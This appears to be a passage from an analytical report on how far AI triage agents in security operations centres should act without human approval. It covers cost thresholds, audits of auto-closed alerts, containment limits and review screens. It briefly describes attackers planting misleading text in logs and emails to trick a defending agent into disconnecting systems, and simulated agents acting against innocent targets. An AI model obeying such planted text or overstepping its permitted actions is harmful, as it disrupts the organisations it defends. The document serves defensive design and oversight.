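CyberAlly is an actual example of this problem. Mohsin and colleagues describe it as a Level 2 system that needs approval for major actions. However, their workflow sends alerts that CyberAlly classifies as benign to an archive, and only suspicious or critical ones to joint review with analysts. The Level 2 label accurately describes the control over containment but gives little idea of how much freedom the system has to dismiss an attack.

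The level numbers also mean different things in different papers. Mohsin and colleagues use Level 3 for an AI that acts under supervision and asks for help when unsure, while Roch and colleagues use it for an AI whose actions a person can veto. A manager who buys a "Level 3" product needs to know who can stop which of its actions, and at which point.

Yaich and colleagues acknowledge that autonomy can vary between phases of the same task. A centre could go further and set a level of autonomy for each judgement. In the mailbox case, the agent could search for other affected accounts without asking, since a read-only search disrupts almost nothing. It could suggest whether the activity is hostile, but leave the analyst to call the clerk. The head of finance could set the value of finance mailboxes before any alert arrived. Whether the agent may then lock the account is a matter of containment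 authority, which depends on the harm that acting or waiting could cause.

### Trust and measured reliability

Mohsin and colleagues' formula and the experts' reasoning both give an AI more freedom as people come to trust it. That makes sense only if people trust the AI more when it is right more often, and the formula doesn't require this.

Consider two hypothetical agents, with the three parts of trust weighted equally and uncertainty at 0.1 for both. One explains itself very well (0.9) but has a poor record (0.3), and the other has these two scores reversed. Both receive a trust score of 0.7 and therefore the same autonomy on any given task. If trust reaches 1, complexity and risk no longer affect the result, and the AI gets full autonomy over even the most dangerous task.

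Explanations help a reviewer check a verdict, and the experts Roch and colleagues interviewed wanted to see what had led to a result. But an explanation can also make the reviewer trust the AI more than they should. A security engineer interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* warned that a language model can produce a persuasive argument for a wrong answer.

Experience with a tool is also a weaker guide to its reliability than it seems. Roch and colleagues' experts described watching a new tool closely, much as they would a new employee, and less closely as it proved reliable. This works for a task with frequent successes and visible failures. But real attacks are so rare that an agent can miss half of them and still seem dependable.

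Measuring an agent's miss rate takes far more cases than an analyst can remember. To show with 95% confidence that an agent misses fewer than one attack in ten, a centre would need to see it catch 29 attacks in a row, because an agent that missed exactly 10% would do so less than 5% of the time. If one alert in a thousand is an attack, 29 attacks would take about 29,000 alerts. A centre with 100 alerts a day would wait more than nine months, and would need an independent way to know which alerts were attacks. It can measure the miss rate sooner by testing the agent on recorded or staged attacks.

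The formula could still be useful if a centre replaced trust with a measured miss rate for the judgement in question. The centre would have to remeasure that rate whenever the model or the logs changed.

### Why write the levels down at all

Despite these faults, stating a crude level is better than leaving the arrangement unspoken. Crowley's survey found more centres using AI outside a defined workflow than inside one. Without a defined workflow, one analyst may ask a chatbot to explain a command while a colleague lets it decide which alerts to close, and their manager may not know about the difference.

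The SOC manager with the nightly backups said this happens gradually. People use a tool, it works, and one day they skip the review because that is easier. They keep skipping it until the model is making more of the decisions and nobody has noticed the change.

Writing the level down lets a centre compare it with actual practice. If the policy requires approval and the logs show analysts approving every case within two seconds, a manager can see that the work has in effect moved up a level. The manager can then restore the review or admit that the AI now decides. A business owner can also dispute a written policy more easily than an analyst's private habit. For example, the head of finance can object to a policy that lets an agent lock finance accounts on payday.

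This defence is strongest when the policy names the judgements that a person must make. An analyst can satisfy "Human approval required" with just a click, whereas a policy of "An analyst must confirm with the account's user who made the rule" lets someone check later whether the analyst made the phone call.

### What analysts hand over now

In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at one organisation sent to GPT-4 over ten months. According to Ndichu and colleagues, 31% of the queries involved understanding, analysing or writing commands, and 22% involved writing or editing text. One-off conversations made up 41% of interactions, although some analysts became regular users.

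*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites these results as evidence that analysts used the model to interpret commands, scripts and system records rather than to make decisions.

That reading is plausible, but a record of queries can't fully establish it. An analyst who asks what a command does and closes the alert because of the answer has relied on the tool for much of the judgement about whether the activity is hostile, even if the question looks modest. Analysts were also limited in what they could delegate, because the tool was a chat assistant and not a triage agent. They used it lightly, averaging about seven queries each per month. The study describes early use of a chatbot in one organisation and provides little evidence about how analysts treat finished investigations.

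Analysts and AI can also share the work of writing. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries written by the AI alone often left out critical details or got facts wrong. When analysts and the AI wrote together, the work took less effort and the summaries could be more readable and consistent.

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* reports interviews with 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, held from January 2025 to April 2026. The practitioners included analysts, engineers, managers and red teamers (staff who attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses). They thought it useful and feasible for language models to produce reports and summaries of threat information, but most rejected handing over core decisions such as detection and incident analysis.

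They also rated five risks that the researchers listed, and over-reliance ranked above hallucination. Most regarded hallucination as critical, but about half blamed it on missing context, such as details of the customer's systems, which a centre can try to supply. Over-reliance changes the behaviour of the people who are supposed to catch the errors. It can grow as the tool improves, because analysts who keep getting good answers have more reason to skip checks.

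The interviewees gave several reasons why analysts accept AI output without checking it. They said that junior analysts lack the knowledge to challenge a confident answer, that heavy workloads make the answer a tempting shortcut, and that tired people check less. Some thought that analysts feel less accountable once they share a decision with a machine. A few admitted that they didn't always verify the output themselves. Several also argued that only experts can reliably spot a model's mistakes, though others thought junior staff would benefit most from AI.

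They feared that this would lead to missed attacks. Older research on SOCs had found that analysts struggled mainly with false alarms, but one security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." Most wanted models to err on the side of false alarms, with people making the final check. Because so few alerts are real attacks, this could soon leave analysts struggling with false alarms again. A SOC that sets its agent to escalate whenever it is uncertain needs enough analysts to examine the escalated alerts.

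These opinions don't measure how often over-reliance causes a missed attack. The researchers chose the five risks and defined them for the participants, which may have made some risks seem more pressing. Still, the participants had used language models, and some described their own lapses.

Many of the interviewees intend to adopt the tools anyway. They said that competitors were investing heavily and that defenders had to keep up with attackers who also use AI. "There's no turning back now," said one engineer, whose SOC was still in the early stages. They have been slower to adopt safeguards. Nearly all the interviewees mentioned retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model with the question, but only one reported using it. Others proposed training models on their own centre's data, but nobody had done so.

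### The case for full autonomy

Some practitioners think keeping a person in the decision is the greater risk. One expert told Roch and colleagues that ransomware, which encrypts an organisation's files for extortion, sometimes breaks out less than an hour after the first infection, so a person's approval could come too late to protect the files. An AI also works the same at night as at noon, and the experts expected it to be more consistent than a tired analyst.

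Scale is another argument for automation. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* reports that the security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees considered automation a necessity at that size. The company already used a language model to help handle "impossible traveller" alerts, which flag an account that signs in from two distant places implausibly close together in time. The clerk's case could easily produce such an alert. An analyst in the same study considered delay worse than an occasional mistake: "If an account is accidentally locked, it's not a big deal." An administrator could unlock it the next day.

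Yaich and colleagues point out that many organisations already let intrusion prevention systems automatically isolate compromised computers under predefined conditions. They also cite a review of 106 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which found that people and AI working together did worse on average than whichever was better alone, with losses concentrated in decision tasks. Adding a reviewer therefore may not improve a verdict. The finding favours removing the person only where the AI alone does better than the person alone, and a centre has to measure both to know.

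The argument is strong for the clerk's mailbox. At 02:51 she is probably asleep, locking her account would disrupt little before morning, and another invoice may reach a criminal with every minute of delay. An agent that locks the account at once and leaves a note for the day shift might well serve the company better than one that waits for approval.

The argument is weaker for other accounts and actions. Locking the account that runs a hospital's medication system could do serious harm within minutes, even if an administrator can unlock it the next day. The agents in Barnes's simulation often acted against innocent targets even when they had correctly identified the attacker, so an organisation may have many such mistakes to undo. Reversibility also helps only if someone notices the mistake. A clerk who can't open her email will call the help desk, but nobody will call when the SOC closes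 a real attack as benign. Speed and reversibility are therefore a much better reason to let an agent lock an account than to let it dismiss an alert.

Even if an AI agent locks accounts without human approval, the business should make some of the judgements behind those locks. The head of finance can specify which accounts must stay open for a payment run, and senior management can decide how many mistaken lockouts it will tolerate to stop a theft. They can discuss both decisions before an incident and write the results into the agent's rules. Otherwise, the agent will lock accounts or leave them open according to defaults set by its vendor or an engineer.

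## When the AI may close an alert or act without a person

Before an agent can close an alert or lock an account on its own, someone has to decide how confident it must be. They can calculate this threshold with simple algebra from how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### The escalation threshold

Let p be the probability that an alert is a real attack, C_FN the cost of a missed attack and C_FP the cost of a false alarm. Closing the alert has an expected cost of p × C_FN, because it does harm only if the attack is real. Escalating it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because it wastes an analyst's time only if the activity is harmless. The agent should therefore escalate when

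p × C_FN ≥ (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold probability of attack for escalating an alert depends only on the ratio of the cost of a missed attack to the cost of a false alarm. If the costs are equal, the threshold is 0.5. If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.091, so the agent should escalate an alert that is 90% likely to be harmless.

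Ten to one is a low ratio for security work. Suppose a harmless alert takes up $15 of an analyst's time, and a criminal who controls the clerk's mailbox can divert a $15,000 payment. The ratio is then 1,000 to 1, and the threshold is about 0.001. An agent following that rule could close an alert only if it had strong evidence that the alert was harmless, and an empty search isn't strong enough.

The formula also assumes that the analyst recognises every attack the agent escalates. If the analyst catches only a share r of them, escalating saves less, and r × C_FN replaces C_FN in the formula. At ten to one, missing half the attacks raises the threshold from 0.091 to 0.167. Poor review therefore makes automatic closure look better, so a centre should find out why its analysts miss attacks before it accepts the higher threshold.

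### Why the probability must be calibrated

The rule works only if p is calibrated, meaning that about 9 in every 100 alerts scored at 9% turn out to be attacks. Suppose an agent scores 100 alerts at 5%, but 15 of them are attacks. If a missed attack counts as ten false alarms, the rule closes all 100 alerts and does as much harm as 150 false alarms, whereas escalating them would have produced only 85. A model that ranks alerts perfectly can still make this mistake, because halving every score would leave the order unchanged but put many attacks below the threshold.

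To calibrate a model, engineers take past alerts with known outcomes, compare each score with how often alerts given that score were attacks, and fit a correction. The correction is valid only for a similar mix of alerts. If half the alerts in the fitting data are attacks, a corrected score of 0.09 means that the alert is about ten times as likely to be harmless as to be an attack. In a queue where one alert in a thousand is an attack, an alert with the same evidence has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being an attack.

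The confidence scores that language-model triage agents write in their reports also need to be compared with outcomes before anyone relies on them, because the agent generates those scores as text like the rest of the report. AIDA's Strategist, for example, reported 0.95 confidence in an attack when a reconnecting mail program could explain the same records. The comparison must include low-scoring alerts, and a centre won't know their outcomes if nobody reviews the alerts the agent closes.

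### A simulation of the rule

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, tested the ten-to-one threshold on UNSW-NB15, a public dataset of labelled network traffic. They treated each record as one alert and used two standard classifiers, a logistic regression and a random forest (which averages many decision trees). The baseline escalated an alert when the classifier's score was at least 0.5. A "misaligned" condition raised the threshold to 0.7, to imitate analysts who act only on high confidence. The "aligned" condition calibrated the scores and used the ten-to-one threshold of 0.091.

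| Classifier | Condition | Missed attacks | False alarms | Cost (10 × missed + false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Baseline, 0.5 | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | Misaligned, 0.7 | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | Aligned, 0.091 | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Baseline, 0.5 | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | Misaligned, 0.7 | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
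| Random forest | Aligned, 0.091 | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

The aligned rule cut the cost by 83% for logistic regression and 93% for the random forest. Chowdhury and Tanvir report that it also had the lowest cost at ratios from 5:1 to 20:1.

No person took part in this test. Chowdhury and Tanvir call the three conditions "interfaces", but each is a formula that turns a score into a decision. They designed a study with 40 participants and left it for future work. The results show what happens when a centre changes the threshold and calibrates the scores, but provide no evidence about how analysts respond to a confidence display. The aligned condition also has a safety rule that escalates any alert scored between 0.45 and 0.55 as uncertain. This rule had no effect because the threshold of 0.091 already escalates all of those alerts.

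The aligned rule escalated about 55% of harmless records with logistic regression and 49% with the random forest. These percentages are estimates, because the paper doesn't print the total number of records. It says it used the benchmark's standard test set, which has 82,332 records according to UNSW, the university that made the benchmark. *A hybrid machine learning method for increasing the performance* gives the sizes of the set's two classes as 45,332 and 37,000, the larger being the attacks. Escalating every record would have missed no attacks and produced a total cost of 37,000, which is lower than the total for logistic regression with the aligned rule. The baselines were also very weak, since both classifiers missed more than half of the attacks at the 0.5 threshold.

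Attacks make up 55% of that test set but 5.4% of a version of the full dataset described in the University of Queensland's *NetFlow v3 Datasets*. In the real queue that Yang and colleagues measured, only about 0.01% of alerts related to a successful attack, although the many failed attempts would probably also count as attacks in a benchmark.

The difference can make the rule worse than closing every alert unread. In a queue of 10,000 alerts with one real attack, the aligned rule would raise nearly 4,900 false alarms to catch it, given the random forest's error rates. If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, closing all 10,000 unread would cost only as much as 10 false alarms. On these figures, the aligned rule costs less than closing everything only if attacks make up more than about 4.6% of the alerts. The formula is sound, but a centre can't take the cost ratio or the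 calibration from a benchmark. It needs its own estimate of what a missed attack costs and scores that reflect how rare attacks are in its own queue.

### When reviewers run out of time

Even a threshold set with the right costs may escalate more alerts than analysts can examine. An analyst who spends 15 minutes on each alert can examine 32 in an eight-hour shift. If the rule escalates 100, the cost of escalating one more also includes leaving another unexamined.

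Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, worked out the best way to share tasks when each person or AI can take only a fixed fraction of them. Each task goes to whoever has the highest expected accuracy after subtracting a penalty for using their time (a "shadow price"), which is larger for anyone in heavy demand. With one analyst and one AI, the analyst gets the alerts on which a person would improve most on the AI, until the analyst's share is full.

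The alerts where an analyst would improve accuracy most may not be the ones the AI is least sure about. Suppose the AI would be right 60% of the time on an obscure network alert and the analyst 65%. On the alert about the clerk's forwarding rule, the AI would be right 80% of the time and the analyst, who can phone the clerk, 98%. If the analyst has time for only one, it should be the forwarding rule, even though the AI is more confident about it, because review improves accuracy by 18 percentage points there and by only 5 on the network alert.

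The shadow price can also change with the queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a language model that hands cases to a limited number of experts, with a penalty for each handover that depends on how busy the system is. This is efficient, but an attacker could exploit it in a SOC by setting off hundreds of noisy alerts, which would raise the shadow price of the analysts' time and lead the AI to close more alerts by itself. A SOC that uses such a rule could reserve some review time for its most valuable systems, however long the queue is.

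Learning to defer trains a model to decide some cases itself and hand the rest to an analyst. Simpler systems hand over whatever the model is unsure of. Learning to defer also estimates how likely the analyst is to be right, so it doesn't send them cases they would probably get wrong too.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to fraud review, where, as in alert triage, positives are rare and some errors do more harm than others. One model flags suspicious bank account applications. A classifier then estimates the chance that each flagged application is fraudulent, and another model estimates each analyst's chance of judging it correctly. For each batch, a solver assigns every case to the classifier or one of nine analysts to minimise expected cost while keeping each within its workload limit.

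The table shows the results when the flagging model raised false alarms on 5% of legitimate applications. The figures are per 100 flagged applications, in units of the cost of one missed fraud.

| Who decides | Missed fraud costs about 18 times a false alarm | Missed fraud costs about 88 times a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Reject every flagged application | 4.79 | 0.96 |
| Classifier alone | 4.58 | 0.96 |
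| Random split between classifier and analysts | 4.0 | 0.80 |
| An earlier learning-to-defer method | 3.63 | 0.84 |
| Alves and colleagues' method | 3.4 | 0.79 |

Alves and colleagues report an average cost reduction of 8.4% across all their scenarios. The right-hand column is closer to security work, where a miss can cost far more than a false alarm. In that column, the method did no better than assigning cases at random. The model of the analysts had failed to predict which cases they would get right. With a less selective flagging model and the same cost ratio, the method did beat random assignment, at 0.74 against 0.87.

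The nine analysts were synthetic. Software generated their decisions by adding errors to the correct answers, with a probability that depended on the case. The system learned from about 2,900 decisions per analyst, all with known outcomes. A SOC of two to ten people would need a long time to collect that many decisions, and few of them would involve real attacks.

Alves and colleagues also warn that some methods train the classifier to do well only on the cases it will handle itself, which leaves it weak on the rest if the analysts are away. A centre staffed by analysts only during office hours would have that problem every night. They add that a skilled analyst who receives the hardest cases may appear to perform worse than others, so they suggest periodically assigning some cases at random to compare analysts fairly.

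Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) applied the method to security alerts in *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer*. An AI labels each alert's severity, and a second model decides whether to accept the label or defer to an analyst, learning from the analyst's corrections. The simulated analyst was always right and had 48 minutes an hour for review, while about 400 alerts arrived. Each critical alert took 4.5 minutes to review, so the analyst could check at most ten an hour.

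Counting all critical alerts, the system raised accuracy on one of two datasets from 62.4% with the AI alone to about 86%, a large improvement. The reported figure of 100% covers only the 348 critical alerts that the system reached before the analyst's time ran out. The other 205, or 37%, kept the AI's original label, which was right 62.4% of the time. The system also sorts alerts by the AI's own severity labels before choosing which to defer to the analyst, so a critical alert that the AI has labelled as minor goes towards the back of the queue, where the analyst is least likely to correct it.

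### Closing benign alerts automatically

The simplest way to save review time is to let the AI close alerts it judges benign and show people only those it judges malicious, which is called the resolve-benign rule. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (2025) describes a machine-learning system that can automate analysts' triage decisions, including the decision that an alert is benign. Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at the company Dariel, told IT-Online that agents can close obvious false positives if they record the reason.

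Under this rule, analysts see every false alarm but none of the missed attacks. If engineers adjust the agent in response to complaints about false alarms, it will gradually close more alerts, and the queue won't show whether any of those were real attacks.

To detect such misses, someone has to recheck a random sample of closed alerts. Suppose a share q of closures are really attacks. The chance of finding none in n random checks is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives approximately q = 3/n. So if an auditor checks n closures and finds no misses, the centre can be 95% confident that the miss rate among closures is below about 3/n. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 checks, or 500 hours at ten minutes each. A centre with 100 alerts a day would have to recheck nearly every closure for a month.

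A miss rate of 1 in 1,000 closed alerts has to be compared with the base rate of attacks. If one alert in 1,000 is an attack, an agent that closed every alert without looking would have the same miss rate. At this base rate, showing that the agent misses fewer than one attack in ten would require checking about 30,000 closed alerts and finding no attacks, so an audit can't replace tests on recorded or staged attacks.

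The bound also depends on the auditor. If the auditor reads the agent's summary and agrees with it, the audit measures how persuasive the summary is. The auditor should start from the original alert and run new searches before seeing the verdict. Even then, if the auditor would recognise only half of the missed attacks, the bound doubles to 6/n. With an auditor who recognises all of them, finding one miss in 3,000 checks raises the bound from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630.

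Auditing all alerts as one pool can hide a problem with one type. If 2,900 of the 3,000 sampled closures came from a noisy web-scan detector, the audit would provide little evidence about mailbox alerts. A centre can sample each alert type separately and take extra cases from the closures most likely to be wrong. The ALERT-BENCH results suggest starting with investigations whose searches returned nothing. These extra cases improve the odds of finding a miss, but the auditor has to keep them out of the 3/n calculation, which requires a random sample. The auditor must restart the count when the vendor changes the model or an engineer changes what the agent can search.

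A centre could allow automatic closure for types of alert with a good audit record and require a person for the rest. The agent should also need positive evidence of a harmless explanation before closing an alert, so it couldn't close the clerk's alert until someone had spoken to her.

### Acting before a person approves

The same reasoning applies to containment. Let D be the cost of the disruption if the agent acts against a harmless target, and L the further loss if the target is under attack and the agent waits for a person. Acting at once has an expected cost of (1 − p) × D, and waiting has an expected cost of p × L. The agent should act at once when

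p > D / (D + L)

The cost of wrongly isolating a machine varies greatly between targets. Suppose it is $2,000 in lost work for an employee's laptop and $400,000 for a critical server, and that an attacker would do $50,000 of further damage on either machine before an analyst responded.

| Target | D | L | Act at once if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's laptop | $2,000 | $50,000 | 0.04 |
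| Critical server | $400,000 | $50,000 | 0.89 |

Here p is the probability that this machine is compromised, which may be much lower than the probability that an attack is under way somewhere. Barnes's simulated agents often acted as if the two probabilities were the same.

L covers only the damage done while the agent waits. It may be small if an analyst is at the next desk, but it may be most of the total loss at 02:51 with nobody on duty. An intrusion reconstructed by Yang and colleagues shows how quickly this damage can grow. At 03:42 one morning in November 2021, an attacker got into a server through a misconfigured database. By 03:44 the attacker had downloaded three files to the server, at least one of them malicious. The attacker then used the server to scan at least 250 outside machines.

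A higher L can also reverse the decision for the critical server. If ransomware is spreading from it and would cost the company $4 million by morning, the threshold falls from 0.89 to 0.09. A permanent rule either forbidding or allowing the agent to isolate critical servers would not work, because the agent should be allowed to do so in this case but not on most other nights. The business has to estimate D and L for both situations in advance.

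The laptop threshold shows the limits of the formula. At exactly 0.04, the agent would isolate about 24 harmless laptops for each one under attack and still break even. Employees wouldn't put up with that for long, and some would probably stop reporting problems to the SOC. Slankamenac suggests that leaders decide which processes can tolerate an agent that acts immediately, and accept that perhaps one or two percent of its actions will be mistakes that someone has to reverse. A centre that sets such a limit is in effect counting lost goodwill as well as lost work in D.

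### Reversibility, time limits and rollback

Slankamenac argues that an agent should have less authority when its actions are harder to reverse, affect more of the organisation or change who has access to what. He would let it gather evidence or isolate one endpoint with little or no approval, require explicit approval for other actions, and prohibit some altogether.

D is lower when someone can quickly undo a mistake. Suppose the $400,000 for the critical server is the cost of an eight-hour outage, and an on-call analyst can examine the case and reconnect the server within 15 minutes. D is then about $12,500. If an intruder could do $40,000 of damage in those 15 minutes, the threshold is 0.24. The agent can act on much weaker evidence because a person will soon correct a mistake. However, some systems take hours to restart after a short interruption, so their D stays high.

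A time limit can enforce this arrangement. The agent isolates the machine for 15 minutes, alerts an analyst, and reconnects it unless the analyst extends the isolation. But if nobody answers, automatic reconnection lets the attacker back in. It is usually safer to keep a laptop isolated until morning. For the critical server, the agent could alert a second person before the time runs out, because leaving it isolated and reconnecting it might both be very expensive.

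The agent can often also choose an action with a lower D. In the mailbox case, it could block forwarding to outside addresses and end the foreign session, which would stop the known leak and leave the clerk's account open. That might not be enough if the attacker still has her password, but it would reduce L while someone tried to reach her. Before deleting the forwarding rule, the agent should save a copy so an analyst can restore it if the clerk made it, or examine it if she didn't.

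An action that looks reversible may destroy the means of reversing it. On 21 April 2010, McAfee distributed an update that caused its antivirus software to misidentify svchost.exe, a file Windows needs to run, as a virus. On computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3, the software automatically removed or quarantined the file. Many lost their network connections or restarted repeatedly. McAfee withdrew the update and issued a fix the same day, but the fix couldn't reach many of the computers over the network, so technicians had to visit them in person.

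The McAfee software used fixed virus signatures and contained no language model, but its failure is directly relevant to automated containment. Quarantining one file on one computer is normally easy to undo. The same mistake on thousands of computers at once did far more harm than that many separate mistakes would have, because the organisations didn't have enough technicians. An agent that isolates laptops could repeat this if a harmless software update resembled an attack on all of them. The formula is applied to one target at a time, so it would allow every isolation. A centre therefore needs a separate cap on how many machines or accounts the agent can contain in an hour before a person must approve more. It also needs a management connection that stays open during isolation, and staff who have practised using it.

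An attacker may provoke such mistakes by planting misleading text in the emails and logs that the agent reads. Someone who can't break into a server might still get the defenders' agent to disconnect it in this way.

For this reason, instructions to the model aren't a reliable limit. Slankamenac gives the example of a prompt that tells an agent not to disable privileged accounts without approval. He says the agent will probably obey, but if the limit matters, the agent shouldn't be able to disable those accounts without a built-in approval step. If the agent may isolate laptops but not the payment server without approval, its account should have permission to isolate only laptops, and the approval system should refuse any request to isolate the server until a named person signs off.

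## What the review screen shows

The person who approves isolating a server or locking the clerk's account usually learns about the case from a screen showing the agent's work. What the screen shows determines which of the agent's errors that person could notice without repeating the investigation.

### Elements and controls

A review screen can present up to six elements, and they differ in the errors they can expose.

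| Element | What it shows | What a reviewer could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Benign, malicious or uncertain | Nothing by itself |
| Evidence | The records behind each claim | A sign-in that doesn't exist or doesn't match the claim |
| Query history | Every search, its terms and its result, including empty results | A search that the agent never ran or ran badly |
| Confidence | How sure the agent is | Little on one alert; over many, whether the scores match outcomes |
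| Explanation | How the evidence led to the verdict | Good evidence that the agent weighed wrongly |
| Proposed action | What the agent wants to do, and to what | The wrong target, or more disruption than the case justifies |

None of these elements can supply local knowledge that the agent lacks, such as the clerk's holiday, so the screen needs to be interactive. The reviewer can then inspect the underlying records, ask the agent a question, add a fact missing from the logs, and rerun the investigation. The reviewer can also correct the verdict or reject the proposed action. These need separate controls because an agent may be right that an attack is under way and still propose acting against an innocent account, as Barnes's simulated agents often did.

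### A commercial example

Microsoft's documentation for its Security Alert Triage Agent describes a screen that could show the clerk's case. The agent works inside Microsoft Defender, a security product, and the alerts it supports include "Possible BEC-related inbox rule", which is still in preview. BEC stands for business email compromise, the kind of mailbox takeover that the clerk's alert suggests.

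When an analyst opens the incident, a card in a side panel shows the verdict and highlights the main incriminating evidence. A "View agent activity" option lists the steps the agent took before it reached the verdict, and another page shows the whole process as a graph. An analyst who disagrees can select "Change classification" to open a form and enter a new verdict and a reason.

For emails that employees report as suspicious, the analyst can also use the reason to teach the agent. The software turns it into a general lesson, shows the analyst a preview, and checks that it doesn't conflict with earlier lessons. Once the analyst saves the lesson, the agent applies it to similar emails, although an administrator can reject it later. The feature doesn't yet cover mailbox-rule alerts, so an analyst who learned that the clerk works abroad every August could correct the verdict on one alert but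 would have to make the same correction on the next.

The agent follows the resolve-benign rule, leaving only malicious verdicts open for an analyst. It also explains its benign verdicts, but an analyst has to go back to a resolved case to read the explanation. The card emphasizes incriminating evidence, which is less useful for checking a benign verdict because the reviewer needs to know what the agent took as proof that the activity was harmless. The performance page reports daily activity, the average time to triage an alert and the computing capacity used, none of which would reveal a missed attack.

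Google's equivalent, described in Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*, adds a confidence level, suggested next steps and a button that reruns the investigation. Reviewers give feedback with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down icon, which can show that they disagree but not why. If the agent classifies an alert as low risk on its first look, it ends the investigation, so the reviewer may have little history to inspect. Google says the agent has investigated more than 5 million alerts, according to TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds*.

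Reviewers who see similar screens can have very different authority. In Red Canary's *Reviewing and Assessing Reported Phishes*, the agent labels an email "Phish" or "Not a Phish", but only a human analyst can set the final assessment. In Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation*, a playbook can use the agent's verdict and confidence score to choose its next steps, so an analyst may read the score as a hint when the playbook is already acting on it.

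### A tool built inside a working centre

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* provides evidence from live alerts of what analysts actually do with a screen, which the makers' documentation doesn't cover. Two doctoral students from the University of South Florida spent about 14 months as tier 1 analysts in the SOC of a large university, where most of the analysts are students working 10 to 20 hours a week. They found that analysts spent much of a shift copying values from one system into another, and a small fraction of it judging whether alerts were real intrusions.

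The researchers built a triage agent, the Companion, to take over the copying. Given a ticket, it looks up outside addresses in threat-intelligence services, searches the log platform for the internal machine that contacted them, and traces that machine to its owner. All its tools are read-only, so a bad run wastes time but changes nothing. It used language models hosted inside the university, mostly GLM-4.7-Flash, so names and internal addresses stayed on the university's network.

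The screen shows each reasoning step, search and raw result as the investigation runs, and keeps them afterwards. The Companion then drafts a report in the centre's usual format. Analysts can question the Companion, add context, or branch the conversation to explore another reading of the evidence. They can also edit its standing instructions, which set the order of searches, when to abandon a line of inquiry, and how to lay out the report.

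The researchers offered the Companion to experienced analysts for the last four months of the fieldwork. They then compared its drafts with the reports the analysts filed on 108 tickets. Six analysts contributed tickets, but three accounted for 100 of the 108. The two researchers coded what the analyst had kept, changed or removed on each ticket, and their separate codings of the last 78 tickets agreed 99% of the time.

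### Why screenshots persuaded analysts

The first version of the Companion reported its lookup results as text. The text was correct, but analysts wouldn't accept it, and one insisted on repeating the queries by hand, which removed the benefit of having an agent.

On 28 May 2026, tickets began to include screenshots. Whenever the Companion looked something up, separate software opened the corresponding page in a browser, took a screenshot and attached it to the draft. The Companion's reasoning and searches did not change.

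The screenshots persuaded analysts because the Companion's model could produce only text, so it couldn't have made them up. A language model can write "the reputation service flagged this address" whether or not the service did, and a reader can't tell without running the lookup again. Analysts were also used to screenshots, having always attached them to their own reports, where readers expected them.

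The researchers measured how similar each filed report was to the Companion's draft. Reports that analysts wrote from scratch scored about 50%, because they named the same addresses and machines as the draft. The median similarity was 50.0% before the change and 96.7% after it. Analysts also kept at least some of the screenshots on 90% of the later tickets. They used the Companion on 1.4% of the centre's tickets in the first four weeks and on 47.9% in the last four.

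Only three tickets predate the screenshots, however, so comparing the medians can't establish how much difference the screenshots made. Analysts were also getting used to the tool and writing their own instructions for it during those months. The best evidence for the screenshots' effect is what analysts told the researchers and what they did. One analyst, for example, repeated correct lookups by hand.

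A screenshot proves that a source returned a certain result, but the agent may have run the wrong query. One analyst told the Companion that its screenshot showed no results because it had searched only the common security log. The screenshot helped because it included the search as well as the empty result. Cropped to the words "no results", it would still have been authentic, but much more misleading because the search would have been hidden.

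### What analysts kept and what they changed

Analysts kept some or all of the draft's text on 91% of the tickets, agreed with its verdict on 67%, and kept its recommended action on 69%. So they were more willing to accept the Companion's description of its findings than its interpretation of them.

The figure for recommendations should exclude the 38 tickets with benign drafts, which recommend no action and so gave analysts nothing to delete. On the other 70, analysts kept the recommendation 36 times, or about half. When they deleted one, they usually kept nearly everything else in the draft.

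The next table compares the verdicts. Some of its entries are calculated from other totals in the paper.

| Companion's verdict | Analyst: benign | Analyst: uncertain | Analyst: malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 | 40 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 | 30 |

Of the 26 uncertain verdicts that analysts closed as benign, 15 came from one familiar signature. It fires when a machine contacts a web address in the default format of a Cloudflare tunnel, a service that makes a program on a private computer reachable from the internet. Criminals use these tunnels to control infected machines, but the analysts knew that it was normal for students at this university to set them up. The Companion had no tool that could provide this information.

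The analysts were probably right about most of those tunnels. But an analyst can't identify the exception just by knowing that the activity is usually harmless, and one who has closed fourteen such alerts may look less carefully at the fifteenth. If the screen shows the device's owner rather than just the word "uncertain", the analyst has someone to ask.

In all seven outright conflicts, the Companion classified the alert as malicious and the analyst classified it as benign. The researchers consider one of these a clear error by the Companion. The alert had included a link to a known piece of malware as background reading, and the Companion reported the malware as if it were on the machine. They regard the other six as judgement calls. In four of those, the firewall had already blocked incoming traffic that matched a malicious signature but came from an address with a clean reputation. The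 Companion gave more weight to the signature, while the analysts gave more weight to the block.

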